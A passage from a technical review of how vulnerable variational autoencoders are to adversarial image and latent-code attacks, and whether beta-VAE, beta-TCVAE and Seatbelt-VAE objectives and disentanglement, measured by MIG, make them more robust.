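up to terms that vanish for small perturbations. Here σ_min is the smallest of the encoder's standard deviations for the image, and p is the probability that an unattacked reconstruction falls within r. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: it is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 at 0.9. The denominator is the Frobenius norm of the encoder Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

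The proof has two steps.

1. A shift in the mean moves the whole cloud of possible codes. Some codes decode to within r and others don't. The shift does most harm if the boundary between them is a flat plane at right angles to the dimension with the least noise. A fraction p of the cloud starts on the good side, so its centre is σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) from the plane. Once the centre reaches the plane, half of the reconstructions fail.
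2. A perturbation of norm ‖δ‖ moves the mean by at most ‖J‖_F‖δ‖, to first order. Dividing the distance from step 1 by ‖J‖_F gives the smallest perturbation that could reach the plane.

A lookup-table VAE has a small bound because its encoder adds little noise, which makes the numerator small, and is steep, which makes the denominator large. Rescaling the latent space changes the raw distance between codes but not the bound, because it changes σ_min and ‖J‖_F by the same factor.

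Suppose σ_min is 0.1, p is 0.9 and the Jacobian norm is 2. The guaranteed margin is then 0.1 × 1.28 / 2, or about 0.064. If we double σ_min and the extra noise lowers p to 0.8, the margin rises to 0.2 × 0.84 / 2, or about 0.084. Doubling σ_min again might lower p to 0.6 and the margin to about 0.051. At p = 0.5 the margin is zero. More noise therefore increases the margin only until it makes the unattacked reconstructions too unreliable.

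The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **First-order approximation.** The encoder's mean must be nearly linear around the image. For networks built from ReLU units, which are linear in pieces, the approximation is exact until a perturbation leaves the current piece.
- **Worst-case decoder.** Real decoders are usually kinder than the flat plane in the proof. If the code had one dimension and the good codes formed an interval centred on the mean, a p of 0.9 would tolerate a shift of 1.64 standard deviations instead of 1.28.
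- **Perturbation of the mean only.** The standard deviations keep their values from the clean image.

The Frobenius norm makes the bound even more conservative, because it is at least as large as the encoder's largest stretch in any single direction. If the encoder stretched ten directions equally, the norm would be √10 times that stretch, and the bound would be about a third of what the largest stretch alone would give. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) derives provable bounds from the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, which limit the slope everywhere instead of only near one image.

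### How well the bound fits

The third assumption is reasonable because the attacks by Camuto and colleagues did most of their damage by changing the mean. They add that a designer can usually hold the standard deviations constant without losing much performance, which makes the assumption hold exactly.

To measure the margin, they ran maximum-damage attacks with five restarts, limiting the perturbation's norm to 10. They then lowered the limit in steps until more than half of the sampled reconstructions stayed within r. Across five separately trained networks and 25 inputs, the relationship between the measured margin and the bound was close to linear. They describe the bound as relatively tight, even though the attacks could change both the mean and the standard deviation. Images with larger measured margins also lost less likelihood under attack.

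An attack can miss the worst perturbation, as the GRILL results show, and the measured margin is then too large. The bound should be no larger than the true margin, as long as the first-order approximation holds. The true margin should then lie between the bound and the measured margin, and because these are close, the attack should have overestimated it only slightly. This comparison covers small, fully connected networks from 2021. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured distortion with their stronger attack but did not remeasure the margins.

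In another experiment, Camuto and colleagues changed the noise directly by training VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. With r fixed at 4, the measured margin grew with the constant. The models with more noise also gave the original image a higher likelihood when the input contained random noise or a maximum-damage perturbation. But their reconstructions of clean images spread out more, which raised the smallest r at which a model could count as robust.

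This is good evidence that noise during training protects a VAE, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the theorem's σ_min. Each model trained with the added noise, which would also have smoothed the decoder and could have changed the encoder Jacobian. There was no comparable test of the Jacobian. When Camuto and colleagues penalised its norm during training, the models generated worse images, which made a fair comparison difficult. They found both larger standard deviations and smaller Jacobians in beta-VAEs with a high β, so that result can't separate the two effects.

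### Which directions an attacker follows

The Frobenius norm summarises the encoder Jacobian in one number and leaves out direction. Khan and Storkey describe the directions with a pullback metric, a matrix that measures a small step in pixel space by how far it moves the code. The code is μ + σ ⊙ ε, so a perturbation δ changes both μ and σ. If we square the resulting change and average over the noise, the cross terms vanish because ε has mean zero. What remains is

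$$\delta^{\top} G\,\delta,\qquad G = J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma ,$$

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation.

A very small perturbation of fixed norm moves the code furthest when it points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 9 and 0.25, a step of 0.1 along the first eigenvector moves the code by 0.3, and the same step along the second moves it by 0.05. The unsupervised attack that Kuzina and colleagues published in 2021 works the same way but uses only J_μ. For larger perturbations, the best direction can change along the way, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

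Khan and Storkey attacked ordinary VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA by moving inputs a single step along the leading eigenvector. The inputs looked almost unchanged, but the reconstructions differed visibly from the originals. Khan and Storkey didn't measure how much more damage an iterative attack would have done.

They also trained beta-VAEs with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10 on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue of G fell, and attacks needed a larger step size to cause the same reconstruction error. The need for a larger step size may partly follow from how they define an attack. They multiply the step size by the eigenvalue, so a model with a smaller eigenvalue receives a smaller perturbation at the same step size.

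Their other score, the von Neumann entropy, is harder to interpret. They compute it as −Σ λ log λ over the eigenvalues λ and take a low value to mean that G treats all directions alike. But two eigenvalues of 0.1 give an entropy of 0.46 and two of 0.01 give 0.09, though the directions are equally balanced in both cases. This entropy is usually computed after scaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1, and equal eigenvalues then give the highest value. The fall in entropy with β could therefore occur because G shrinks overall, without any change in the balance between directions.

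G describes only the encoder, so moving the input along G's leading direction may change the latent code without changing the output image much. G's eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the latent space. Doubling every mean and standard deviation multiplies the eigenvalues by four, even if the decoder compensates. Khan and Storkey repeated their analysis with the decoder's Jacobian included, which removes both problems. The largest eigenvalues were higher with the decoder included, but a higher β still reduced them.

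Finally, Khan and Storkey tried to fill the gaps in the latent space. They blended pairs of training images and penalised the VAE when the code of a blend differed from the same blend of the two codes, or when the blended code failed to decode to the blended image. This lowered the largest eigenvalue on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The result fits the gap explanation, but the penalty also pushes the encoder to behave linearly between images, which could lower the eigenvalue by itself. Khan and Storkey note that some gaps may remain after this training.

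## Do training objectives built for disentanglement make VAEs harder to attack?

The margin theorem implies that a VAE should resist attack better if its encoder adds more noise and is less sensitive to changes in the input. Researchers had already developed training objectives that change both properties, but they did so to obtain disentangled codes. Most robustness experiments use the beta-VAE or the beta-TCVAE, which adds a penalty on one part of the KL term.

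### The beta-VAE and overlap

A beta-VAE multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, worked out what a larger β does to the encoder's noise. If the prior and the posterior are both Gaussian, then up to a constant and a rescaling of the latent space, the beta-VAE's objective is the ordinary ELBO plus

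$$\frac{\beta-1}{2}\,\log|S(x)| ,$$

where S(x) is the covariance matrix of the posterior. This term directly rewards noise. With ten latent dimensions and β = 5, doubling every standard deviation adds about 28 nats to the objective, which the model has to weigh against the resulting loss of accuracy.

More noise means more overlap, a term Willetts and colleagues took from Mathieu and colleagues. Mathieu and colleagues argue that a useful code needs a moderate amount of overlap. With too little, the VAE behaves like a lookup table. With too much, many different images could have produced the same code, so the code carries little information about any of them.

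The added term favours no particular choice of latent axes, because rotating the latent space leaves |S| unchanged. When Mathieu and colleagues raised β on a dataset of simple 2D shapes, with the usual Gaussian prior, their disentanglement score did not improve. Kumar and Poole (2020) point out in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that the encoder can, in theory, favour some axes indirectly. Most encoders can only output posteriors with independent dimensions. If those dimensions have different variances, rotating the posterior makes them correlated, so the encoder cannot represent it and the objective gets worse. However, training may not find the best solution.

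### Penalising total correlation alone

The KL term, averaged over the dataset, splits into three parts when the prior treats the latent dimensions as independent:

$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\right) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right).$$

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior and q(z_j) is its distribution along dimension j. The first part is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The second is the total correlation, which is zero when the latent dimensions are independent. The third measures how much each dimension's distribution differs from the prior.

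A beta-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. The beta-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies only the total correlation (TC), so its objective is

$$\mathrm{ELBO} - (\beta-1)\,\mathrm{TC}.$$

According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), Chen and colleagues also tried other weightings but got their best results by raising only the weight on this penalty. Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent penalty, but they train an extra network to estimate it, while Chen and colleagues estimate it from each batch of training images. Chen and colleagues' estimate is biased, and with small batches the model behaves much like a beta-VAE, so Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images.

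The narrower penalty reduces reconstruction quality less, as a small example shows. Suppose half of the images have codes very near (1, 1) and the other half very near (−1, −1). Either coordinate then predicts the other, and the total correlation is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the encoder moves half of each group to the two empty corners, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the coordinates become independent and the total correlation falls to zero. The code now distinguishes four groups of images instead of two, so it carries more information. A beta-VAE would multiply the penalty on that extra information by β. At a very large β, its encoder gives every image a posterior close to the prior, so the decoder can no longer tell the images apart.

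In the same example, the penalty does nothing to fill the empty space between the four clusters, because their total correlation is zero. Willetts and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty smooths out only gaps that do not lie along the latent axes.

Willetts and colleagues compared the beta-VAE and the beta-TCVAE on CelebA. As β rose, the likelihood of the reconstructions and the ELBO both fell more slowly in the beta-TCVAE. At β = 10, the norms of the beta-VAE's posterior standard deviations clustered around one value, while the beta-TCVAE's spread over a range above it. Willetts and colleagues take this as a sign that the beta-TCVAE's posteriors overlap more. The evidence is incomplete, because overlap depends on how large the standard deviations are relative to the distances between the posteriors' means. Total correlation does not change when the whole latent space stretches, so a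 beta-TCVAE could have larger standard deviations without more overlap if its means were also further apart. The other parts of the KL term limit such stretching but don't rule it out.

### How a larger beta changes the encoder

For a given decoder, Camuto and colleagues derived the posterior that maximises the beta-VAE's objective:

$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

Dividing the β-VAE objective by β gives an ordinary ELBO with the likelihood raised to the power 1/β. An ELBO is highest when the encoder outputs the exact posterior for its likelihood, which in this case is called a tempered posterior. Raising β flattens the likelihood, so the image has less influence on the code, and as β goes to infinity the posterior approaches the prior. If the tempered posterior isn't Gaussian, a standard VAE encoder can only approximate it, because its output is Gaussian.

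In one dimension we can compute the effect. Let the image and the code each be a single number, with a standard Gaussian prior. The decoder returns the code unchanged, so its slope is 1, and its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we hold the decoder fixed, the tempered posterior has

$$\mu = \frac{x}{1+0.01\beta},\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+100/\beta}}.$$

Raising β from 1 to 10 increases the encoder's standard deviation from about 0.10 to 0.30 and reduces its slope from 0.99 to 0.91. According to the margin theorem, both changes should make the VAE harder to attack.

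In this example, nearly all of the gain in robustness from raising β comes from the smaller slope rather than the extra noise. Suppose we tolerate reconstructions up to 0.5 away from the original reconstruction. An attacker succeeds by shifting the mean reconstruction by about 0.5, which takes a perturbation of 0.505 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 10. The theorem's lower bound, however, falls from about 0.49 to 0.43, because more of the unattacked reconstructions land outside the tolerated distance. The extra noise helps little here because the decoder is fixed and already smooth. In a real VAE, noise during training also smooths the decoder, a benefit that this calculation leaves out.

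To explain the smaller slope in real networks, Camuto and colleagues use an approximation by Kumar and Poole. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, the loss of a beta-VAE is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\|x-g(\mu(x))\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\mu(x)\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\log\left|I+\frac{1}{\beta}J_g^{\top}J_g\right| ,$$

where J_g is the Jacobian of the decoder. The second term penalises long codes, and the third penalises a steep decoder. Together they limit how far the model can flatten its decoder by spreading out its codes. Kumar and Poole derived the formula for small β, but on MNIST it stayed close to the true objective over a fairly wide range.

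This formula doesn't contain the encoder Jacobian, so Camuto and colleagues introduce it by replacing μ(x) with Jx, the Jacobian times the image. The two are equal for a ReLU network without bias terms, but with biases they differ by an offset. Even when they are equal, a short Jx only means that the encoder responds weakly to changes along the direction of the image itself, and an attacker can choose any direction. Penalizing long codes draws them closer together, which makes a smaller Jacobian plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

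The smaller Jacobians that Camuto and colleagues measured at high β are therefore more convincing than the derivation. Captions in their appendix describe the norm as increasing, but this is probably a mistake, since the captions present it as support for a theory that predicts a decrease. On MNIST, the robustness margins they measured also grew with β. However, too high a β leaves the model with no margin. Under maximum-damage attacks, models with a high β still gave the original image a high likelihood when the perturbations were large.

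### Attacks on the beta-TCVAE

Willetts and colleagues first ran latent attacks on beta-TCVAEs trained on three sets of synthetic images: dSprites (simple 2D shapes), Chairs and 3D Faces. They attacked 20 images for each latent size from 4 to 128 dimensions, varying the penalty on the perturbation's size, λ, over 50 values from about one millionth to one million. On all three datasets, the attacker's final loss was much higher for models with β above 1 than for the ordinary VAE. Latent size made little difference.

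In many cases the loss fell again at the largest values of β. Willetts and colleagues attribute this to the weaker pressure on the model to reconstruct well. When codes carry less information, the posteriors of any two images differ less, so the attacker starts closer to the target.

The main experiments used Chairs, 3D Faces and CelebA. Willetts and colleagues drew 10 random pairs of original and target images from each dataset and again tried 50 values of λ, which made 500 attacks of each type on every model. They ran the latent attack with KL divergence, the output attack, and a new latent attack that uses the 2-Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians with independent dimensions, this distance is the square root of ‖μ_a − μ_t‖² + ‖σ_a − σ_t‖², with subscript a for the attacked image and t for the target. It depends on the scale of the latent space but doesn't divide the gap between the means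 by the posterior's variance. They report the final attack loss and the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code for Chairs and 3D Faces. Models with the total correlation penalty outperformed ordinary VAEs under all three attacks.

The final attack loss is hard to interpret, partly because posteriors differ in width between models and partly because the averages appear to include every value of λ. At the largest values, the penalty for altering the image usually exceeds the resulting reduction in divergence, so the attacker leaves the image almost unchanged. The loss is then close to the divergence between the posteriors of two clean images, which can be higher simply because a model encodes different images further apart, whether or not it resists attack.

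### The Seatbelt-VAE

Even with its milder penalty, a beta-TCVAE loses detail as β rises. Willetts and colleagues tried to recover this detail with a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables, z¹ to z^L. They first used a chain in which each layer determines the distribution of the layer below and only z¹ feeds the decoder. Adding a total correlation penalty to this model did not make it more robust. They conjecture that an attacker needs to change only z¹, because the decoder receives no other layer directly.

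They therefore gave the decoder all the layers at once, so that the model becomes

$$p(x,z^1,\dots,z^L)=p(x|z^1,\dots,z^L)\,p(z^L)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}p(z^i|z^{i+1}).$$

An attacker who matches z¹ to the target but leaves the other layers unchanged now gives the decoder a mixture of two images' codes. The objective of this model, the Seatbelt-VAE, applies the extra penalty to the top layer alone:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-(\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z^L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j^L)\right).$$

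The Seatbelt-VAE with a single layer is a beta-TCVAE, and with β = 1 it is an ordinary hierarchical VAE. Willetts and colleagues attacked all its layers together by minimizing the sum of the divergences between each layer's posterior for the attacked input and its posterior for the target. This worked slightly better than attacking only the top or bottom layer.

The Seatbelt-VAEs were the most robust models in the study. On Chairs and 3D Faces, the KL attack loss at the largest β and greatest depth was about ten million times that of the ordinary VAE, and the target's negative log-likelihood roughly doubled. The single-layer beta-TCVAE showed no comparable rise. In the attack meant to turn Hugh Jackman into Anna Wintour, the Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman, while the beta-TCVAE's looked like neither person.

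The factor of ten million greatly overstates the effect on the images, because a KL divergence has no upper limit. If the target's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.001 in one latent dimension and the attacked image's has 1, that dimension alone adds about 500,000 nats, even if the means are equal and the decoder barely uses the dimension. Summing over the layers raises the loss further. The negative log-likelihood, which doubled, is a better guide because it depends on the decoded image.

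The Seatbelt-VAE also reconstructed clean images better than the beta-TCVAE. Its ELBO, computed without the extra penalty, fell more slowly as β rose. With four layers and β = 20, its reconstructions of CelebA faces kept facial features that were missing from the beta-TCVAE's.

Depth alone probably doesn't explain the protection, since Kuzina and colleagues easily fooled NVAE through its top layers. But the design of a hierarchy can matter even without a disentanglement penalty. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) compares a very deep VAE with a version that uses context based on the discrete cosine transform, which separates coarse image patterns from fine ones. Latent attacks on 50 test images per dataset changed the reconstructions less when the model had this context. Part of the Seatbelt-VAE's advantage could likewise come from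 how its layers connect to the decoder.

### Do blurry reconstructions explain the gain?

A heavily regularised VAE reconstructs every image less accurately. Its output under attack can therefore differ from the target even when the attacker matches the target's code exactly. If so, the target's negative log-likelihood would rise with β without any gain in robustness.

Willetts and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the target's distance from its own clean reconstruction, which measures blur, with its distance from the attacked output, using beta-TCVAEs on dSprites, Chairs and 3D Faces. Under latent attacks, the distance to the attacked output grew faster than the distance to the clean reconstruction as β rose, so blur cannot account for all of the increase.

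They acknowledge that this difference was much less clear for output attacks. That weakens the reply, although output attacks were generally less effective in their experiments. As with DRAW, a model that resists latent attacks may not resist output attacks.

Measuring only distance from the target also misses part of the damage. The beta-TCVAE that turned Jackman into an unrecognisable face defeated the targeted attack but still failed to reconstruct him. Camuto and colleagues address this for beta-VAEs with maximum-damage attacks, in which they score the attacked code by the likelihood it gives the original image.

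### Attacks on classifiers that use the VAE

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the VAEs' reconstructions and latent codes. The attacker picked a target image with a different label and ran the latent attack on the VAE with λ = 1. Each cell in the table below shows the accuracy on clean images, calculated from the reported drops, followed by the accuracy under attack. "MLP" is a small fully connected network.

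| Dataset and classifier | VAE | Beta-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, MLP on reconstructions | 0.52 → 0.17 | 0.51 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| SVHN, convolutional on reconstructions | 0.67 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.67 → 0.41 |
| SVHN, MLP on latent codes | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.69 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP on reconstructions | 0.49 → 0.17 | 0.46 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional on reconstructions | 0.44 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
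| CIFAR-10, MLP on latent codes | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.39 |

These results are easier to interpret than the attack losses because accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the latent space. Clean accuracy was similar across the models except for the classifier on CIFAR-10 codes, where both regularised models scored eight or nine points lower than the ordinary VAE. Under attack, the ordinary VAE lost far more accuracy than the regularised models.

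However, the attack tried to match another image's whole posterior and did not target the classifiers. An attacker who knew the classifier could instead push the code across the nearest decision boundary, which may take a smaller change. Using a single λ also adds some uncertainty, because the same penalty can lead to perturbations of different sizes in different models.

### How far the results extend

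The experiments covered few image pairs and small models, with five convolutional layers in the encoders and at most five layers of latent variables in the Seatbelt-VAEs. Willetts and colleagues varied the type of attack but did not design one against their defence. Such an attack might average its gradients over many draws of the encoder's noise, or reweight the Seatbelt-VAE's layers so that one with a very large divergence doesn't dominate the loss. In 2025, the GRILL attack of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues damaged a VAE with a total correlation penalty somewhat more than earlier attacks did.

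Later results on beta-VAEs are mixed. The attacks by Kuzina and colleagues in 2021 still moved reconstructions towards the target at higher values of β. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) compares β at 1, 5 and 10 on faces, and finds the best reconstructions of attacked images at 5. This fits the earlier finding that too large a β reduces robustness. The paper shows the faces that the attacks damaged most in the ordinary VAE (β = 1), which biases the comparison against β = 1 but shouldn't favour 5 over 10.

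The same work identifies a risk in the smoother model. At β = 5, some attacked images of older women and men were reconstructed to look like members of the majority group. A gender classifier was more accurate on the attacked reconstructions at β = 5 than on those from the ordinary VAE, but a clear reconstruction can still show the wrong face. A system that relies on the reconstruction might be less accurate for people from smaller groups, even though the VAE appears to have repaired the image.

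*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) finds that promoting disentanglement in beta-TCVAEs may make them less robust to attacks that perturb the latent code directly instead of the image. These attacks bypass the encoder, so a less steep encoder gives no protection, and the result doesn't contradict the experiments on altered images. It matters for systems that transmit or store codes, where an attacker may be able to change a code after encoding.

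## Is disentanglement itself what protects the model?

There is fairly good evidence that training objectives designed for disentanglement make VAEs harder to attack when the attacker changes the input image. This doesn't show that the disentangled code itself protects the model, because the same objectives also change the encoder's noise and its sensitivity to the input, which could explain the protection instead.

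Willetts and colleagues make only the first claim. They write that they are not suggesting that disentangled representations should be any more robust, and that the improvements they found do not generally come from noticeably better disentanglement. Testing the second claim requires a measure of disentanglement that is separate from the training objective.

### How the mutual information gap works

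The measure they used is the mutual information gap (MIG), which comes from the same paper by Chen and colleagues as the beta-TCVAE. It requires images with known factors, such as synthetic faces. For each factor, we compute how much information each latent dimension carries about it and take the difference between the two highest values. Dividing by the factor's entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over all K factors gives the score:

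$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)} ,$$

where v_k is a factor, H is its entropy, and z_(1) and z_(2) are the two dimensions that carry the most information about it.

Suppose a set of faces has four equally common head rotations and two equally common kinds of lighting, so rotation has an entropy of 2 bits and lighting has 1 bit. The table gives the information, in bits, that each dimension of a three-dimensional code might carry.

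| Factor | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head rotation | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lighting | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The MIG is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35. Lighting scores poorly even though the code captures most of it, because two dimensions carry nearly the same amount of information about it.

A high MIG doesn't guarantee disentanglement in the everyday sense. *L-VAE* (2025) classes MIG as a measure of compactness, which is highest when each factor is represented by a single dimension, but that dimension may also represent other factors. If dimension 1 took eight distinct values, one for each combination of rotation and lighting, and the other dimensions carried no information, the MIG would be 1 even though dimension 1 mixes both factors.

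MIG also measures only the codes of unaltered images. An encoder could store head rotation in dimension 1 for every natural face and still let a faint pixel pattern change that dimension's value greatly. An attacker could then rotate the reconstructed head, but this vulnerability would not lower the model's MIG.

### Comparing MIG with attack results

In an appendix, Willetts and colleagues plot MIG against the attack's final loss for beta-TCVAEs trained on 3D Faces and Chairs. They used β values of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 8 or 32 latent dimensions. They found no simple correspondence between a higher MIG and a higher attack loss.

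This is the most direct test of the second claim in their paper, but it is a weak one. They report no correlation coefficient, and the attack loss is an unreliable way to compare models whose posteriors differ in width. There are only 12 combinations of β and latent size. If each gave one model per dataset, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Both β and latent size also vary across the plot, and their effects could hide a modest effect of disentanglement. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the second claim.

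Disentanglement could even help some attackers. If one latent dimension controlled rotation, an attacker who wanted to rotate an object would need to move only that dimension. Willetts and colleagues tried to rotate a heart from dSprites in this way and report that their regularised models resisted the attack, the Seatbelt-VAE most of all. However, they don't show that rotation had its own dimension in any of these models.

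### Why a larger penalty does not guarantee disentanglement

We can't use β as a substitute for MIG, because unsupervised training may fail to disentangle the code at any β. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone are not enough to identify a disentangled code, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this holds even with infinite data. Their theorem covers arbitrary data, though, and real data may have structure that favours the disentangled code.

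In practice, how disentangled a model became depended heavily on chance. Locatello and colleagues trained models on seven datasets using six methods, including the beta-VAE and the beta-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the seed. No rule for choosing the penalty strength consistently gave the best score, and the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the total correlation did not reliably indicate which models were well disentangled.

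They also found that a stronger penalty generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the codes' means. One exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means. The difference matters because MIG and similar scores normally use the means.

Encoder noise may explain part of the protection. Suppose the means in two latent dimensions are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, which gives a total correlation of 0.51 nats. If the encoder adds independent noise with variance 1, the correlation between the sampled codes falls to 0.4 and their total correlation to 0.09 nats, but the means are as correlated as before. Because encoder noise also tends to protect a VAE, training could lower the total correlation penalty and make the model more robust without disentangling anything.

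### Rotating the code without changing the attack

Rotating the latent axes can mix the factors without changing the images a VAE generates, so we can ask whether it changes an attack. Take a trained VAE with mean μ, posterior covariance Σ and decoder g, and choose a rotation matrix R. A second VAE rotates every code and undoes the rotation in the decoder:

$$\mu'(x)=R\mu(x),\qquad \Sigma'(x)=R\,\Sigma(x)R^{\top},\qquad g'(z)=g(R^{\top}z).$$

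The two VAEs produce the same distribution of reconstructions for every input, clean or attacked, so output attacks and maximum-damage attacks work equally well on both, and the VAEs have equal robustness margins. A latent attack also has the same loss on both, because applying the same rotation to two posteriors doesn't change the KL divergence between them. With a standard Gaussian prior, the VAEs also have the same ELBO.

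Their MIG scores can be completely different. Suppose head rotation a and lighting b each take the values −1 and 1, independently and with equal probability. The first VAE stores them in separate dimensions with almost no noise, so its MIG is 1. If R turns the latent space by 45 degrees, the new dimensions contain

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

When a and b are equal, which happens half the time, their sum reveals both factors. Otherwise the sum is zero and reveals neither. The difference reveals both factors only when a and b differ. Each dimension therefore carries half a bit about each factor, so the gap between the two dimensions is zero for both factors and the MIG falls from 1 to 0. The total correlation rises from 0 to 0.69 nats, so a beta-TCVAE's objective would favour the first VAE although the two are equally robust.

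The drop in MIG comes entirely from the choice of axes. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) proposes a variant of MIG that first projects the codes onto estimated directions for the factors. If this variant estimated those directions correctly here, the rotated code would score well again.

The argument is exact if the encoder can output any covariance matrix. It is also exact if each posterior has the same standard deviation in every dimension, because rotating a spherical distribution doesn't change its shape. In those cases, disentanglement as MIG measures it cannot be what makes a VAE robust. Training might still tend to produce models that are both disentangled and robust, but some other property would have to explain the robustness.

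The argument is weaker for the usual diagonal posterior because, as Kumar and Poole noted, a rotation can introduce correlations that the encoder cannot represent. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension has a variance of 0.13, and the correlation between them has a magnitude of 0.92. The closest diagonal posterior, by the KL divergence that the ELBO depends on, has a standard deviation of about 0.14 in both dimensions. If the original posterior was exact, the rotation lowers the ELBO by about 1 nat per image.

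The encoder now adds much less noise in the direction that had a standard deviation of 0.5, and this could make the model easier to attack. Axis alignment may therefore matter in an ordinary VAE, but the alignment that matters here is with the directions in which the decoder tolerates more or less noise. Those directions need not correspond to factors that a person would name, such as head rotation or lighting.

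### When the attacker changes the code directly

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* links disentanglement to weaker resistance against altered codes. Lu and Chen assume an attacker who can intercept a code and see the decoder's output for any code, without needing to know how the decoder works. The attacker tries to find a code within a distance ε of the original that makes the reconstruction as different as possible, or as close as possible to a chosen target.

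Their experiments use PGD, which needs the decoder's gradients. An attacker who can only see outputs would have to estimate those gradients, so the experiments give the attacker more access than the stated threat model requires.

Lu and Chen trained beta-TCVAEs on MNIST and tried to make them output an all-black image. They measured image quality as ε increased and summarised each curve by an area. A larger area means more resistance. The table shows the results for LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed with a neural network, and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

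| β | Area from LPIPS | Area from SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0843 |
| 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0848 |
| 10 | 0.0203 | 0.0833 |
| 30 | 0.0196 | 0.0813 |
| 50 | 0.0179 | 0.0744 |

The areas fell by 14% and 12% from β = 1 to β = 50, mostly above β = 10, the highest value in Willetts and colleagues' comparison with MIG. Up to β = 10, the areas changed by less than 3%, and the SSIM result at β = 5 was slightly better than at β = 1. The default attack was also coarse, since each step moved every entry of the code by 1, while ε was at most 1 in the MNIST attacks on ordinary VAEs. Small differences between models could therefore partly reflect how well the attack happened to work.

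Lu and Chen conclude that stronger disentangling damages robustness in the latent space. But they use β to represent disentanglement and report no MIG or similar score, so their experiment, like those on altered images, shows only the effect of increasing the penalty. The rotation argument applies here too, because rotating the latent space doesn't change the distance between two codes.

A VAE can become more robust to changes in the image while becoming less robust to changes in the code. Suppose one VAE's encoder doubles the size of a small perturbation and its decoder triples the result, so a change in the pixels grows sixfold. In another VAE, the encoder halves the perturbation and the decoder multiplies the result by six, so the same change grows only threefold. The second VAE is harder to attack through the pixels. But an attacker who changes the code bypasses the encoder, and that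 change grows sixfold in the second VAE and only threefold in the first.

Accurate reconstruction can force this trade-off. When a real face turns slightly, the reconstruction should turn by the same amount, so a less sensitive encoder needs a more sensitive decoder along that direction. Lu and Chen didn't measure the sensitivity of either network, so this explanation remains untested.

A similar reversal occurs without any disentanglement penalty. Tabacof and colleagues altered images and found VAEs slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders. Lu and Chen altered codes instead, and found that autoencoders without encoder noise did better than the matching VAEs. The autoencoders' areas were 11% to 14% larger on MNIST, but the difference on CelebA was about 1% or less.

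Lu and Chen also tried to remove the weakness through training. After each ordinary training step, they used PGD to find damaging codes near those of the current images. They then updated only the decoder, so that it would reconstruct the original images from those damaging codes. The attack used an ε of 0.05 during training.

Measured by LPIPS, the retrained model was clearly more robust. Measured by SSIM, it did better against small attacks but worse against large ones, which Lu and Chen attribute to the small ε used in training. The extra training steps leave the encoder unchanged, so they don't directly protect against an altered image that moves the code much further than 0.05.

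### Supervised models

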